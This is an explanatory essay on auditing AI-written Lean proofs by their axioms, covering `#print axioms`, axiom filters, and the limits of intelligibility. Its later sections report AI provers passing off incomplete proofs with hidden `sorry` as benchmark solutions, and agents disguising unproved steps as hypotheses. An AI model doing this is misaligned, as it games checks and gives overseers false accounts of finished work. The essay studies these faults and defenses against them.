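# Auditing machine-generated proofs by the axioms they use, and whether a formally checked proof can be unintelligible

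## What is a formally checked proof, and why might listing its axioms make it less opaque?

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a fixed logical language so that a computer program can check every step. Proofs in journals and textbooks instead mix prose with symbols and skip steps that the author trusts readers to fill in. They are accepted as correct once other mathematicians have read them and found no mistake. People write formal proofs, and the statements to be proved, in software called a proof assistant; well-known ones include Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and Metamath. According to Adam Marblestone, in *Asterisk*, work on Rocq (long known as Coq) began in 1984 and Isabelle first appeared in 1986. In 2005 Coq was used to formalize the proof of the four color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match.

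For most of that history, whoever wrote a formal proof also understood it, usually because they were translating an argument they already knew. But AI systems now write formal proofs too long for anyone to read. One is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed) that appeared in November 2026 and runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Some people respond to worries about such proofs by pointing out that a program can list everything they assume. How well this addresses the worries depends on what exactly the program lists.

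### One small theorem

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun both => And.intro (And.right both) (And.left both)
```

`theorem` introduces a statement and its proof. `swap_and` is the theorem's name, which the author can choose freely. `(p q : Prop)` introduces two letters that stand for any propositions; `Prop` is Lean's term for the type of propositions. The statement, `p ∧ q → q ∧ p`, comes after the next colon. `∧` means "and" and the arrow means "implies", so the statement is that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold.

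Everything after `:=` is the proof. In Lean, a proof of an implication is a function that takes a proof of the first part and returns a proof of the second. `fun both =>` opens such a function, and can be read as "take any proof of p ∧ q, and call it `both`". `And.right both` extracts the proof of q, and `And.left both` extracts the proof of p. `And.intro` then joins them, in their new order, into a proof of q ∧ p. The proof works much like a program that swaps the two members of a pair, a comparison that also appears in Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*.

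The general scheme is called "propositions as types". Each statement is a type, its proofs are the objects of that type, and checking a proof means checking that an object has that type.

The distinction between a theorem's statement and its proof matters for what follows. Anyone can read the first line of `swap_and`, which is the statement, and ignore the second, which is the proof. Lean's logic reflects this distinction in a rule called proof irrelevance, which treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Once a theorem has been proved, people can use it in later proofs without reading its proof.

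The separation means that Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. If the author had absent-mindedly typed `p ∧ q → p ∧ q` and kept the name `swap_and`, Lean would have accepted a proof of that too, and the name would have misled everyone who relied on it. Naskrecki notes in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026) that the checker certifies that the proof establishes the statement, not that the statement captures what the mathematician had in mind. People have to compare the formal statement with the intended claim separately, in what is called the statement check.

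### The script and the proof object

Few people write long proofs in the style of `swap_and`. They write scripts of commands, called tactics, and so do AI systems. A script for the same theorem might look like this:

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro both
  apply And.intro
  case left => exact And.right both
  case right => exact And.left both
```

The script is a set of instructions for building a proof, as Lean's chapter on tactics explains, and not yet the proof itself. Lean runs the instructions and produces a proof object (the technical name is "proof term"). For either version of `swap_and` the object comes to roughly this:

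```
fun (p q : Prop) (both : And p q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q both) (@And.left p q both)
```

Each use of `And.intro`, `And.right` and `And.left` now includes the propositions it applies to, which the author left out. For a theorem this small, the additions are only tedious. In serious mathematics, a fully detailed proof is so complicated that the main challenge, according to the introduction to Lean's tutorial, is to have the computer fill in as many details as possible. A one-word command can start a long automatic search whose result nobody looks at.

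The kernel is the part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects the finished object. In Rocq too, according to Rocq Prover's *Core language*, tactics build a proof term that the kernel then verifies. Developers deliberately keep kernels small. Naskrecki puts Lean's at a couple of thousand lines of code, against well over two million for the library of mathematics it checks. *What is the kernel?*, a guide by ammkrn, explains why by citing the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on what he calls the de Bruijn criterion. The search for a proof can be complicated and buggy, as long as a small, trustworthy program checks the result. Lean can also export its proof objects so that an independent checker, a separately written program, can check them again.

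This arrangement removes one kind of opacity, because people can understand the kernel even though nobody can read the proof that goes into it. The kernel is short enough to read, and ammkrn thinks a determined amateur could write a replacement, though it would take more than an afternoon. Mathematicians can therefore learn how the checker works, although *Proof in the time of machines* (2023) anticipates that they will come to use proof checkers as "black boxes", believing the verdict without understanding what the machine is doing.

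### Axioms and libraries

An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. In Lean, anyone can add one with a single line, even if it is false. Lean's reference manual gives an example in which the user declares a contradiction as an axiom and then proves that 2 equals 5. The kernel accepts the proof because the conclusion does follow from the axiom. Lean has three standard axioms of its own, which people regard as harmless for ordinary mathematics. One of them, `Classical.choice`, is a version of the axiom of choice that supplies a member of any collection shown to be nonempty.

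Most of what a working proof uses, though, comes from a library, a shared collection of theorems and definitions that others have contributed. Lean's main library, Mathlib, held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions in July 2026, by Naskrecki's count. A new proof can use any of these by name, but it then depends on whatever axioms they rest on, as does any later proof that uses it.

`swap_and` uses no axioms. It needs only the definition of "and" and the basic rules of Lean's logic, which Lean doesn't count as axioms. So an empty axiom list doesn't mean that a proof depends on nothing.

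### The audit argument

Suppose an AI system produces a proof that the kernel accepts but no person can follow. A critic might object that readers can't tell what such a proof assumes, which matters because mathematicians disagree about foundations. Constructivists, for example, do not accept the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) as a general principle, so they reject many proofs by contradiction. When a proof is readable, they can see where it uses a contested principle and argue about whether that principle belongs there.

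The reply is what I will call the audit argument, for want of a standard name.

1. A formal proof reaches the kernel as a complete object, which contains a reference to every axiom, definition and earlier theorem that the proof uses.
2. A program can follow these references, through as many layers of earlier theorems as there are, and print every axiom it meets.
3. A user can reject any proof whose axiom list goes beyond an approved set. (Such a rule is an axiom filter.)
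4. So nobody needs to read a formal proof in order to find out which axioms it assumes, or to refuse it for assuming too much.
5. Therefore, the opacity of a machine-made proof is limited.

Lean has the software that the first three premises describe. According to its reference manual, Lean tracks axioms automatically for this purpose, lists the ones a proof uses with the command `#print axioms`, and can raise an error if an update to someone else's library brings in an unwanted axiom. If a Lean proof uses the general law of excluded middle, `Classical.choice` will be on the list, because Lean derives the law from it. A constructivist can therefore find out in seconds whether to accept the proof, without reading it.

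That is a good reply to the objection as stated, but a weaker one if the critic wanted to know which assumptions the proof really needs. The list shows that a principle is used somewhere in the proof, but not where, or whether it could have been avoided.

The larger difficulty is that the argument establishes only that a machine proof's axioms cannot stay hidden. Some versions of it also conclude that no machine proof can be unintelligible, since one can always filter it by its axioms. That stronger conclusion requires a further premise, that anyone who knows what a proof assumes understands the proof. Nobody has given a reason to believe this, and it is not hard to find cases against it.

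### What a proof assumes and why its conclusion holds

Lean's reference manual has a toy program that takes a whole number and returns it if it is odd, or the next number up if it is even. The proof that the program does this depends on Lean's three standard axioms. Naskrecki describes a far larger project, with 100 public theorems, that formalized a research paper on building every function of a scientific calculator from a single operation. Its axiom audit lists the same three axioms. Someone who had only the two lists could not tell which came from the toy program and which from the research paper, and could not explain either one.

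The audit argument runs together two questions: whether we know what a proof assumes, and whether we know why its conclusion holds. For `swap_and` we can answer both, but the second answer comes from following the two halves as they change places, and the axiom list contributes nothing to it. (What it takes to know why a theorem holds is disputed, and needs a discussion of its own.)

Neither question is the same as whether the theorem is true, which people can want to know for its own sake. A 2018 exchange on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list considered an imagined proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. One participant doubted that a proof would be very valuable if we understood nothing about it except that it had passed a proof checker. Rodriguez Caballero (2018), in *unintelligible proofs*, replied that some papers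 assume the hypothesis and others assume its negation, so knowing which of them to continue would already be progress until somebody came to understand the proof. These views don't really conflict, because a verdict can be useful to people who build on the theorem even if it doesn't show them why the theorem is true.

The mathematician David Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that unintelligible proofs, "even if correct", add nothing to the body of mathematics. His main example is the company Math Inc's Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which has some 200,000 lines and no concepts or interfaces that others could reuse. He expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer, Mathlib, and a layer he calls "Mathslop", whose results we know to be correct through proofs that no human has ever understood.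 He also imagines an AI company spending a few billion dollars of computing on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a Lean proof of 2,000,000 lines, though he doesn't expect exactly this to happen.

Listing the axioms does not answer Bessis's complaint. He grants that the proofs may be correct, and his complaint would still apply if every proof passed an audit of its axioms.

A formally checked proof can still be readable. Isabelle has a proof language, Isar, designed for people to read, and Rodriguez Caballero found his own theorem easier to follow in Isar than in his manuscript, because he had to write out all the details for the computer. Paulson (2023), in *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics*, reports that he and his colleagues were never satisfied with formalization alone and wanted legible proofs. At the time, he thought that the computer seldom got further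 than the mathematician. He added that if automation ever did find truly deep proofs, we would have to insist on intelligible justifications too.

### Three claims about unintelligible proofs

Let us call a proof intelligible if a competent person can grasp its reasons, explain them and reuse them, beyond checking it step by step. The claim that checked proofs can be unintelligible might then mean any of the following:

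- **Some checked proofs are unintelligible.**
- **Every theorem has an unintelligible checked proof.**
- **Some theorems have no intelligible proof at all.**

The three claims differ in their quantifiers. In the same order, they are that at least one theorem has an unintelligible checked proof, that every theorem has one, and that at least one theorem has no intelligible proof, even an informal one.

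A single example would establish that some checked proofs are unintelligible, though somebody may later explain a proof that nobody understands yet. The claim that every theorem has an unintelligible checked proof is much stronger. It implies that even `swap_and`, which takes one line to prove, also has a checked proof that no competent person could make sense of. The claim that some theorems have no intelligible proof is stronger in a different way. A single unreadable proof couldn't establish it, because the same theorem may also have a readable one. If Bessis is right, Math Inc's 200,000 lines on sphere packing are unintelligible, but mathematicians can study Viazovska's own proofs of the same theorems.

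A "theorem" here is a statement with a checked proof, so each of the two stronger claims implies that some checked proofs are unintelligible. Neither claim implies the other. Every theorem might have both an intelligible proof and an unintelligible one, or a few theorems might have only unintelligible proofs while very simple theorems have only intelligible ones.

If the bold form of the audit argument worked, it would refute all three claims about unintelligible checked proofs by showing that there are no such proofs. The modest form is compatible with all three claims.

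## How does a proof assistant list what a theorem depends on?

The audit argument depends on a program being able to follow a proof's references through every layer of earlier results and print the axioms it reaches. Lean's command for this is `#print axioms`, and the procedure it uses is simple enough to carry out by hand.

Lean keeps a table of everything declared in the current file and the files it imports. Each entry, whether a theorem, definition or axiom, is called a constant and has a name and a type. A theorem's type is its statement. Most constants also have a value, which for a theorem is the finished proof object. An axiom has a statement but no proof.

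The documentation of Lean describes the procedure in one line, as collecting all the axioms that a constant uses "transitively", which means directly or through other constants. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Start with the name of the theorem.
2. If the name is already on the list of visited constants, skip it. Otherwise add it to that list and look it up in the table.
3. If the constant is an axiom, add its name to the axiom list.
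4. Find every constant that occurs in its statement and, if it has one, in its proof.
5. Go back to step 2 with each of those names in turn.
6. When no names are left, print the axiom list.

The program needs to store only the names it has visited and the axioms it has found, and Lean's implementation stores nothing else.

The procedure would be impractical without step 2. Suppose that in a chain of thirty theorems, each uses the one before it twice, and the first uses some basic lemma twice. Without a list of visited constants, the program would follow over a billion routes from the last theorem down to the lemma. With the list, it looks up only 31 names.

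The procedure reads the proof object, not the script the author typed, so an axiom that a tactic put into the proof without the author noticing still appears on the list.

### A walk by hand

Take the law of excluded middle, which Lean's library proves under the name `Classical.em`. If we leave out basic definitions (such as those of "or" and "not") and a few intermediate results, its dependency graph has six nodes:

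```
Classical.em
├── Classical.choose
│   └── Classical.choice    (axiom)
├── funext
│   └── Quot.sound          (axiom)
└── propext                 (axiom)
```

`Classical.choose` picks an object with a given property once we know one exists. `funext` is the theorem that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.

| Step | Constant looked up | Constants it uses | Axiom list afterwards |
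|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Classical.em` | `Classical.choose`, `funext`, `propext` | empty |
| 2 | `Classical.choose` | `Classical.choice` | empty |
| 3 | `Classical.choice` | none (axiom) | `Classical.choice` |
| 4 | `funext` | `Quot.sound` | `Classical.choice` |
| 5 | `Quot.sound` | none (axiom) | `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` |
| 6 | `propext` | none (axiom) | `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound`, `propext` |

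Lean's own output for `Classical.em`, which the Japanese guide lean-ja's *#print axioms* reproduces, has the same three names.

The Lean manual's theorem `double_neg_elim` states that "not not P" and "P" are equal. Its one-line proof applies `propext` to a library result that rests on excluded middle (`Classical.em`). When Lean traces the theorem's dependencies, it reaches `propext` directly and again through `Classical.em`, but lists it only once.

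### Listing library results instead

The same walk lists library results if we change step 3 so that the program keeps the name of every theorem it visits. For excluded middle, the new list would include `Classical.choose_spec` (the fact that a chosen object really has the property) and `funext`. The list for a serious theorem can be very long because it goes down to elementary facts about equality, so people usually cut it short.

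One way to do so is to stop after a single round, which leaves only the results that the proof uses directly. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, Aaron Liu posted a few lines of code that do this by collecting the constants in a theorem's statement and proof. Another way is to stop whenever the walk enters Mathlib, which leaves the library results that a new project uses by name.

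People have also adapted the walk to find where an unwanted axiom comes in. Böving (2024) posted a version that collects results directly using Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The `#print dependents` command in Batteries, an add-on library for Lean, works in the opposite direction from `#print axioms`. The user names an axiom to avoid, and the command prints the theorems in the file that depend on it, along with the results they refer to through which the dependence arises.

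So although the printed axiom list doesn't show where a proof uses an axiom, anyone with the proof object can find out.

### The three standard axioms

Nearly every axiom list in Lean consists of some or all of the same three axioms. The *Axioms and Computation* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains each one.

**Propositional extensionality** (`propext`) states that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. We saw earlier that "p and q" implies "q and p", and the converse holds for the same reason. The two are therefore equivalent even without the axiom, but we need `propext` to conclude that they are the same proposition and replace one with the other wherever it occurs.

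**Quotient soundness** (`Quot.sound`) lets us treat different things as the same. Suppose we care only about the remainders of numbers on division by 7. We would like a new type in which 4 and 11 are equal, because both leave remainder 4. Mathematicians call such a type a quotient. Lean has built-in operations for forming quotients, but these alone don't make 4 and 11 equal, since they would work just as well if the new type were the same as the old one. The axiom makes related elements, here numbers with the same remainder, equal in the quotient.

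`Quot.sound` also gives us `funext`. To prove it, we form a quotient by grouping together all functions that agree on every input. We can apply a whole group to an input, since every function in the group gives the same output. If f and g agree on every input, their groups are equal by `Quot.sound`. The function that applies f's group to each input is f itself, and the same holds for g, so f and g are equal too.

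**Choice** (`Classical.choice`) supplies a member of any nonempty type without specifying which member it is or how to find it. The other two axioms only let us prove more equations, whereas choice produces an object from just the fact that one exists. If a definition uses choice to produce data, Lean cannot compile it into a program, so the author has to mark it `noncomputable`.

### How choice gets into ordinary proofs

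When `Classical.choice` appears in a theorem's list of axioms, the proof usually doesn't do anything exotic, such as selecting elements from infinitely many sets at once.

The Lean manual's toy program `nextOdd` rounds a number up to an odd number. It finds the result by an ordinary calculation that Lean can run. Tactics then build the proof that the result is right, by splitting it into the cases where the input is odd and where it is not, and proving each one. No axiom appears in the code, but the list of axioms it depends on, printed in the manual's chapter *Axioms*, includes choice.

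This argument doesn't need choice. We can find out whether a number is odd by dividing it by 2, so even a constructivist accepts that it either is or isn't. The manual doesn't say which tactic introduces choice. A likely explanation is that general-purpose tactics use library results that have to work for every proposition, including those that no calculation can settle. Splitting a proof into cases according to whether an arbitrary proposition holds requires excluded middle, which Lean derives from choice.

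This derivation is known as Diaconescu's theorem, and the Lean tutorial sketches it. It is short, though it feels like a trick. Let p be any proposition. Define two collections of propositions:

- U contains a proposition x if x is equal to True, or if p holds.
- V contains a proposition x if x is equal to False, or if p holds.

Whatever p is, U contains True and V contains False, so neither collection is empty. Choice therefore gives us a member u of U and a member v of V.

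Since u is in U, either u is True or p holds. Since v is in V, either v is False or p holds. So either p holds, or u is True and v is False, in which case u and v are different.

Now suppose that p holds. Then every proposition belongs to both U and V. In Lean, a collection of propositions is a function that takes each proposition to the claim that it belongs. `propext` makes the two claims about each proposition equal, and `funext` then makes the two functions, U and V, equal. Choice takes a collection and a proof that it is nonempty. Since the collections are equal and proof irrelevance makes the two proofs count as the same, choice gives the same result for both, so u and v are equal.

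So if p holds, u and v are equal. It follows that if u and v are different, p does not hold. We already know that either p holds or u and v are different, so either p holds or it does not.

The proof uses all three axioms, which is why they often appear together. A mathematician who writes "either the sequence is bounded or it isn't" would not normally think of this as using the axiom of choice, but in Lean this step will usually put `Classical.choice` on the list.

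### Entries that call for a closer look

Lean's manual lists seven standard axioms. Three are used in mathematics, and the other four only mark proofs that are unfinished or that rely on more than the kernel.

An author who wants to put off part of a proof can type `sorry` in its place. Lean issues a warning and fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which proves any statement. The lean-ja guide uses `sorry` to "prove" a contradiction, and `#print axioms` then lists `sorryAx` as a dependency.

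The `sorryAx` entry is most useful when the `sorry` is in an earlier result that the theorem uses. When Lean accepts a theorem, the editor shows a blue double check mark beside it. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the mark appears even if an earlier result contains a `sorry`, so someone who looked only at the final theorem would see no sign of the gap. `sorryAx` still appears on the final theorem's list because the walk goes through the earlier results.

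The remaining three concern compiled code. Suppose a proof needs the fact that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The kernel can do the sum using its own computation rules, but this is very slow for large calculations. A tactic called `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and asserts the answer. This can be much faster, but we have to trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel, along with every annotation in the libraries that replaces a function with a supposedly equivalent faster one.

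Older versions of Lean marked such proofs with an axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`. Its statement is `True`, so it adds nothing mathematically, and its only purpose is to appear on the list. In February 2026, *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced that the tactic now creates a separate axiom for each calculation, stating its result. For the sum above, the entry is `bigSum._native.native_decide.ax_1`, where `bigSum` is the name of the theorem. Readers can look up exactly which result the proof takes from the compiled code, and can jump from the axiom's name to the tactic that added it.

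The change would have broken any filter that rejected proofs by looking for the name `Lean.trustCompiler`, because the new axioms have other names. A filter that allows only the three standard axioms rejects proofs that use the old axiom or any of the new ones.

It also shows why a phrase like "no axioms" needs checking. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a Lean analysis of a trading card game with 2,627 theorems, describes a "zero-axiom, zero-sorry standard", meaning that the project declares no axioms of its own. But some of its proofs use `native_decide`. The paper discloses this and has a table that separates the theorems fully checked by the kernel from those that rely on the compiler. In current versions of Lean, each use of the tactic would add an axiom to the list.

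Any other name on the list is an axiom that somebody has declared, and the theorem is only as good as that axiom.

### Rocq, Isabelle and Metamath

Rocq's version of the command is `Print Assumptions`. It traces dependencies in much the same way and prints each axiom with its statement, or "Closed under the global context" if there are none. It also reports places where the user switched off one of the kernel's safety checks, such as the check that recursive functions terminate. A related command, `Print All Dependencies`, also lists the theorems and definitions the result depends on.

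Rocq's lists differ from Lean's because Rocq's standard library provides excluded middle and several forms of choice as separate axioms. The list for a proof by cases in Rocq can therefore include excluded middle without choice. Someone who accepts excluded middle but doubts choice can learn from this list whether the proof is acceptable. Lean's list would include `Classical.choice` whether the proof used choice directly or only excluded middle.

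Isabelle's kernel builds a theorem by applying rules of inference and normally discards most of the details, so there is no complete proof object to inspect afterwards. It does record which earlier theorems went into the new one and whether an oracle was used. An oracle is code outside the kernel whose results Isabelle accepts as theorems. The command `thm_oracles` lists all the oracles behind a theorem, including indirect ones. Isabelle's `sorry` command and proof by running compiled code both count as oracles, so `thm_oracles` reports roughly the same things as Lean's warning entries. It does not list axioms, so an auditor must find any user-added axioms another way.

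Metamath has the most detailed lists of the four. On the website of its main library, each theorem's page lists the axioms used to prove it. Metamath has almost no built-in logic beyond substituting one expression for another, so even modus ponens (the rule that takes us from "p" and "p implies q" to "q") counts as an axiom. Our theorem `swap_and` has an empty axiom list in Lean, but its counterpart in Metamath's main library depends on modus ponens and on axioms for "implies" and "not". In that library, excluded middle follows from the basic axioms of logic, so arguing by cases does not by itself add the axiom of choice to a theorem's list.

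We therefore can't compare lists across systems by counting their entries. The same elementary argument may have an empty list in Lean and a list of several axioms in Metamath, and an Isabelle proof can have an empty list of oracles whatever axioms it uses.

### Axiom filters in use

The usual filter in Lean is a simple one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something, asks that `#print axioms` return the three standard axioms or some subset of them. (It also asks for a statement check, which no list of axioms can replace.)

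Some projects need a different filter. Brasca (2025), in *Checking which axioms are used in a project*, asked how to make sure that a whole project never used `Classical.choice`. He was working on synthetic differential geometry, an approach to calculus that uses infinitely small quantities. He calls it "anticlassical", and its basic axiom contradicts excluded middle. Since Lean derives excluded middle from choice, using choice even once alongside that axiom would let him prove anything. His filter therefore has to reject choice, which the usual filter permits, and allow the basic axiom of his geometry, which the usual filter forbids.

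A paper can also supply a filter for anyone who wants to check its proofs. *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026) comes with a short configuration file that names sixteen theorems and the axioms they may use. A referee can run a Lean tool called comparator with this file to check, among other things, that the proofs use only the permitted axioms. The referee does not need to read the modules that contain the proofs.

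People can forget to run a filter, and a later change to a library can bring in an axiom after the check. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* (2026) addresses both problems by turning the axiom lists into tests. The paper is about the Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but cooperating alone is risky. The main theorem is that if players commit through a certain verified mechanism, declaring cooperation is never worse for a player than the alternative, whatever the others do. For each of the project's 56 declarations, the file records the expected axiom list next to a `#print axioms` command. A second command, `#guard_msgs`, compares the expected list with the actual one, and the build fails if they differ.

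A test that pins a theorem's list of axioms is stricter than the usual filter. If a theorem that had used only `propext` began to use choice, it would still pass the filter, since both are permitted, but it would fail the pinned test. A theorem that stopped using an axiom would also fail the pinned test.

The same project assumes that a player's declaration faithfully reflects what the player intends to do. None of the 56 lists includes this assumption, because the formalization states it as an explicit condition, not as an axiom. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) make the general point about their own work on decision theory in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, where several theorems take a difficult step as a named hypothesis. They explain that an axiom report on such a theorem does not show that the theorem has no assumptions. Readers have to look for those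 in the theorem's statement.

The largest calculation among these examples is in Mian and Siddique (2026), *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*. A whole number is powerful if every prime that divides it divides it at least twice. For example, 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 9 (3 × 3) are powerful. The conjecture, which remains open, is that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. Mian and Siddique proved in Lean that there is no such triple below 10^14.

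The proof first narrows the search to triples whose first and third numbers are odd. If the first number were even, either it or the third would be divisible by 2 but not by 4, and so would not be powerful. Only seven pairs of odd powerful numbers below 10^14 differ by 2, and in each pair the number between them is not powerful. The smallest pair, for example, is 25 and 27, and the number between them is 26, which is 2 × 13.

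Most of the work is showing that there are no other pairs. Earlier, larger searches, up to 10^22, relied on programs that nobody had verified. Mian and Siddique wanted a proof that used only the three standard axioms, which ruled out `native_decide`, so the kernel had to do all the calculation. A single large calculation took 12.6 seconds up to 10^8 but ran out of usable memory at 10^9, so they divided the range into intervals and proved a small theorem, or certificate, for each. There are 320 certificates for a first result up to 10^12 and 3,204 for the result up to 10^14. Checking all 3,524 took the kernel about 46 hours of processor time.

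The project's axiom filter runs two checks automatically each time someone changes the code. The first checks the axiom list of each of the 61 theorems named in a manifest, including the main results and every named lemma in the argument. The second covers 260 theorems across the whole library, in case the manifest omits something. Both reject `sorryAx`, any trace of `native_decide`, and every axiom beyond the standard three.

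The 3,524 certificates take too much processor time to check again on every change, so the script reads stored records of the axiom lists from the original build. Mian and Siddique have frozen the source files that the records describe. The automatic check rebuilds only the library of lemmas, up to a version of the main theorem that assumes all the certificates are correct. A reader who wants the axiom list of the unconditional theorem has to trust the stored record or check the certificates again.

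## Which faults does an axiom filter catch, and which does it miss?

An axiom filter rejects unfinished proofs and proofs that depend on an axiom outside the approved set. Proofs with either fault can still compile. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a proof-checking service run by the company Axiom Math, says both faults are common in AI-generated proofs.

### Unfinished proofs and added axioms

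Developers usually test an AI prover, a language model trained to write formal proofs, on a fixed set of problems and publish the share it solves. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, audits the proofs behind such figures for three provers, using proofs the developers released. The software inspects each proof's axioms, searches for forbidden tactics, looks for counterexamples to the statement, and scores how well the formal statement matches the original problem.

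The axiom inspection applied two filters to 635 proofs of problems from miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics. The lenient filter allows the axioms that mark a proof as relying on Lean's compiler, and the strict one does not. All 635 proofs passed the lenient filter. All 438 proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also passed the strict one, as did 186 of the 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. The other eleven used `native_decide`.

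The third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, had no proofs to audit because its developers' "released proofs" for miniF2F were just the problem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. The prover may well have solved the problems, but nobody could tell from those files.

The eleven theorems that failed the strict filter needn't be false, but a reader who accepts them has to trust the compiler. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a case where that trust was misplaced. Lean's ordinary evaluator and its compiled code gave different answers about whether a certain piece of text was empty. Together, the two answers gave a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report, and removed the remaining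 mismatch within five days. A proof of this kind has to use a result from compiled code, so a strict filter rejects it even if nobody has found the bug yet.

The filter made a larger difference in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), which compares a search method with asking a model for many complete proofs. In the search, the model proposes intermediate steps, tries to prove them, and spends more attempts on the steps that look promising. Vamshi and Yang audited every proof that compiled, from three provers on four sets of problems, by adding a `#print axioms` command and compiling the file again.

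Two of the provers had no hidden gaps. The third, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had several on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from the Putnam competition for university students:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Complete proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

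Without the audit, 19 of the 44 problems in the last row would have wrongly counted as solved. The usual scan for `sorry` had missed them. The faulty proofs used the `apply?` tactic, which searches the library for a result that might help. It should leave a visible `sorry` if the proof is incomplete, but under certain conditions it didn't. The proof object still referred to `sorryAx`, so the axiom list showed that the proofs were incomplete.

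Search produced more false successes than asking for complete proofs, though Vamshi and Yang do not claim that the search method caused them. DeepSeek's developers had already reported that the model tended to produce such proofs, and a search can give it more chances to get one accepted. The danger is greater in training. Xin and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for every proof that compiles teaches it to exploit a check that accepts `sorry`.

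### Assumptions in hypotheses and definitions

A proof with a clean axiom list can still have other faults, and people worried about these before AI systems wrote formal proofs. In *Flyspecking Flyspeck* (2014), Mark Adams discussed why a skeptic might doubt the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. He proposed moving the proof to HOL Zero, a proof assistant he had designed to be especially trustworthy, and auditing it there. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), he argued more generally that formalizations can contain errors and need a rigorous, independent audit. The Kepler proof has over 500,000 lines, so an auditor has to know which parts to check.

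One place is the statement. Here is a theorem that Lean accepts:

```
theorem largest_number (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) :
    ∀ m : Nat, m ≤ n :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The conclusion, on the second line, is that every whole number m is at most n, which is false because there is no largest whole number. The theorem can still be proved because its hypothesis, `h`, is that n is less than 0. No n satisfies this, since Lean's type `Nat` contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on. The proof uses the library result `Nat.not_lt_zero` to contradict `h`, then derives the conclusion with `absurd`, which can prove any statement from a contradiction.

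Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. It is true because it applies only to numbers that don't exist. `#print axioms` reports that it depends on no axioms, so it passes even a filter that forbids every axiom.

The hypothesis is easy to spot here, but a definition can hide it:

```
def Huge (n : Nat) : Prop := n < 0

theorem largest_number (n : Nat) (h : Huge n) :
    ∀ m : Nat, m ≤ n :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
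```

The theorem now appears to concern huge numbers. A reader has to look up `Huge` to learn that no number satisfies its definition. In a research project, the reader may have to trace through several other definitions to find the one that matters.

One defense is to give an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, which proves that they can hold together. No such example exists for `largest_number`. But an example rules out only complete vacuity. A theorem whose hypotheses hold in many cases can still assume the step that was hard to prove.

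A large project on quantum complexity ran into this repeatedly. The theorem MIP* = RE is about a referee who questions two provers and must decide whether to believe them. The provers share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. The theorem implies that a referee can use such questions to confirm, for example, that a given computer program eventually halts, however long the program runs. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, used AI agents to formalize one of the main components of the proof. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days under human supervision.

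On 29 April 2026, 114 of the 283 statements on the project's list were not fully formalized, but the work looked nearly finished because only the main theorem still had an explicit `sorry`. An agent that could not construct an object needed for a lemma could instead assume its existence as a hypothesis. The lemma then compiled with nothing suspicious on its axiom list, but anyone who used it later had to supply the object.

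Several early drafts had faults of this general kind:

- A lemma was supposed to construct a certain quantum measurement, but assumed that the measurement existed and had the required properties.
- Another was supposed to produce measurements close to a given one, on the same mathematical space. Its statement also allowed a trivial measurement on an unrelated one-dimensional space, so the trivial one was enough to prove it.
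- The published paper equates a sum over the edges of a network with a matrix expression. The draft defined the sum as the matrix expression, so the equation held by definition and the proof established nothing about the sum.

When the agents restored the intended statements, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from one to ten. This was an improvement, because the axiom list includes a `sorry` but not a hypothesis. The last placeholder disappeared on 23 May.

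Lu and colleagues also wrote programs to look for the problem. One flags hypotheses that repeat a theorem's conclusion, and another flags names that suggest an unproved intermediate assumption. When they later ran the second program on old versions of the project, it flagged 63 statements in the 6 May version and none from 11 May onward, the day it became part of the automatic checks. Such programs find only the patterns their authors thought of, so they may miss a definition that has the wrong meaning.

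So one of the mathematicians who wrote the original proof compared the statements of the main theorems with the published ones. He and the project team then went through the definitions those theorems depend on, down to Lean's basic notions.

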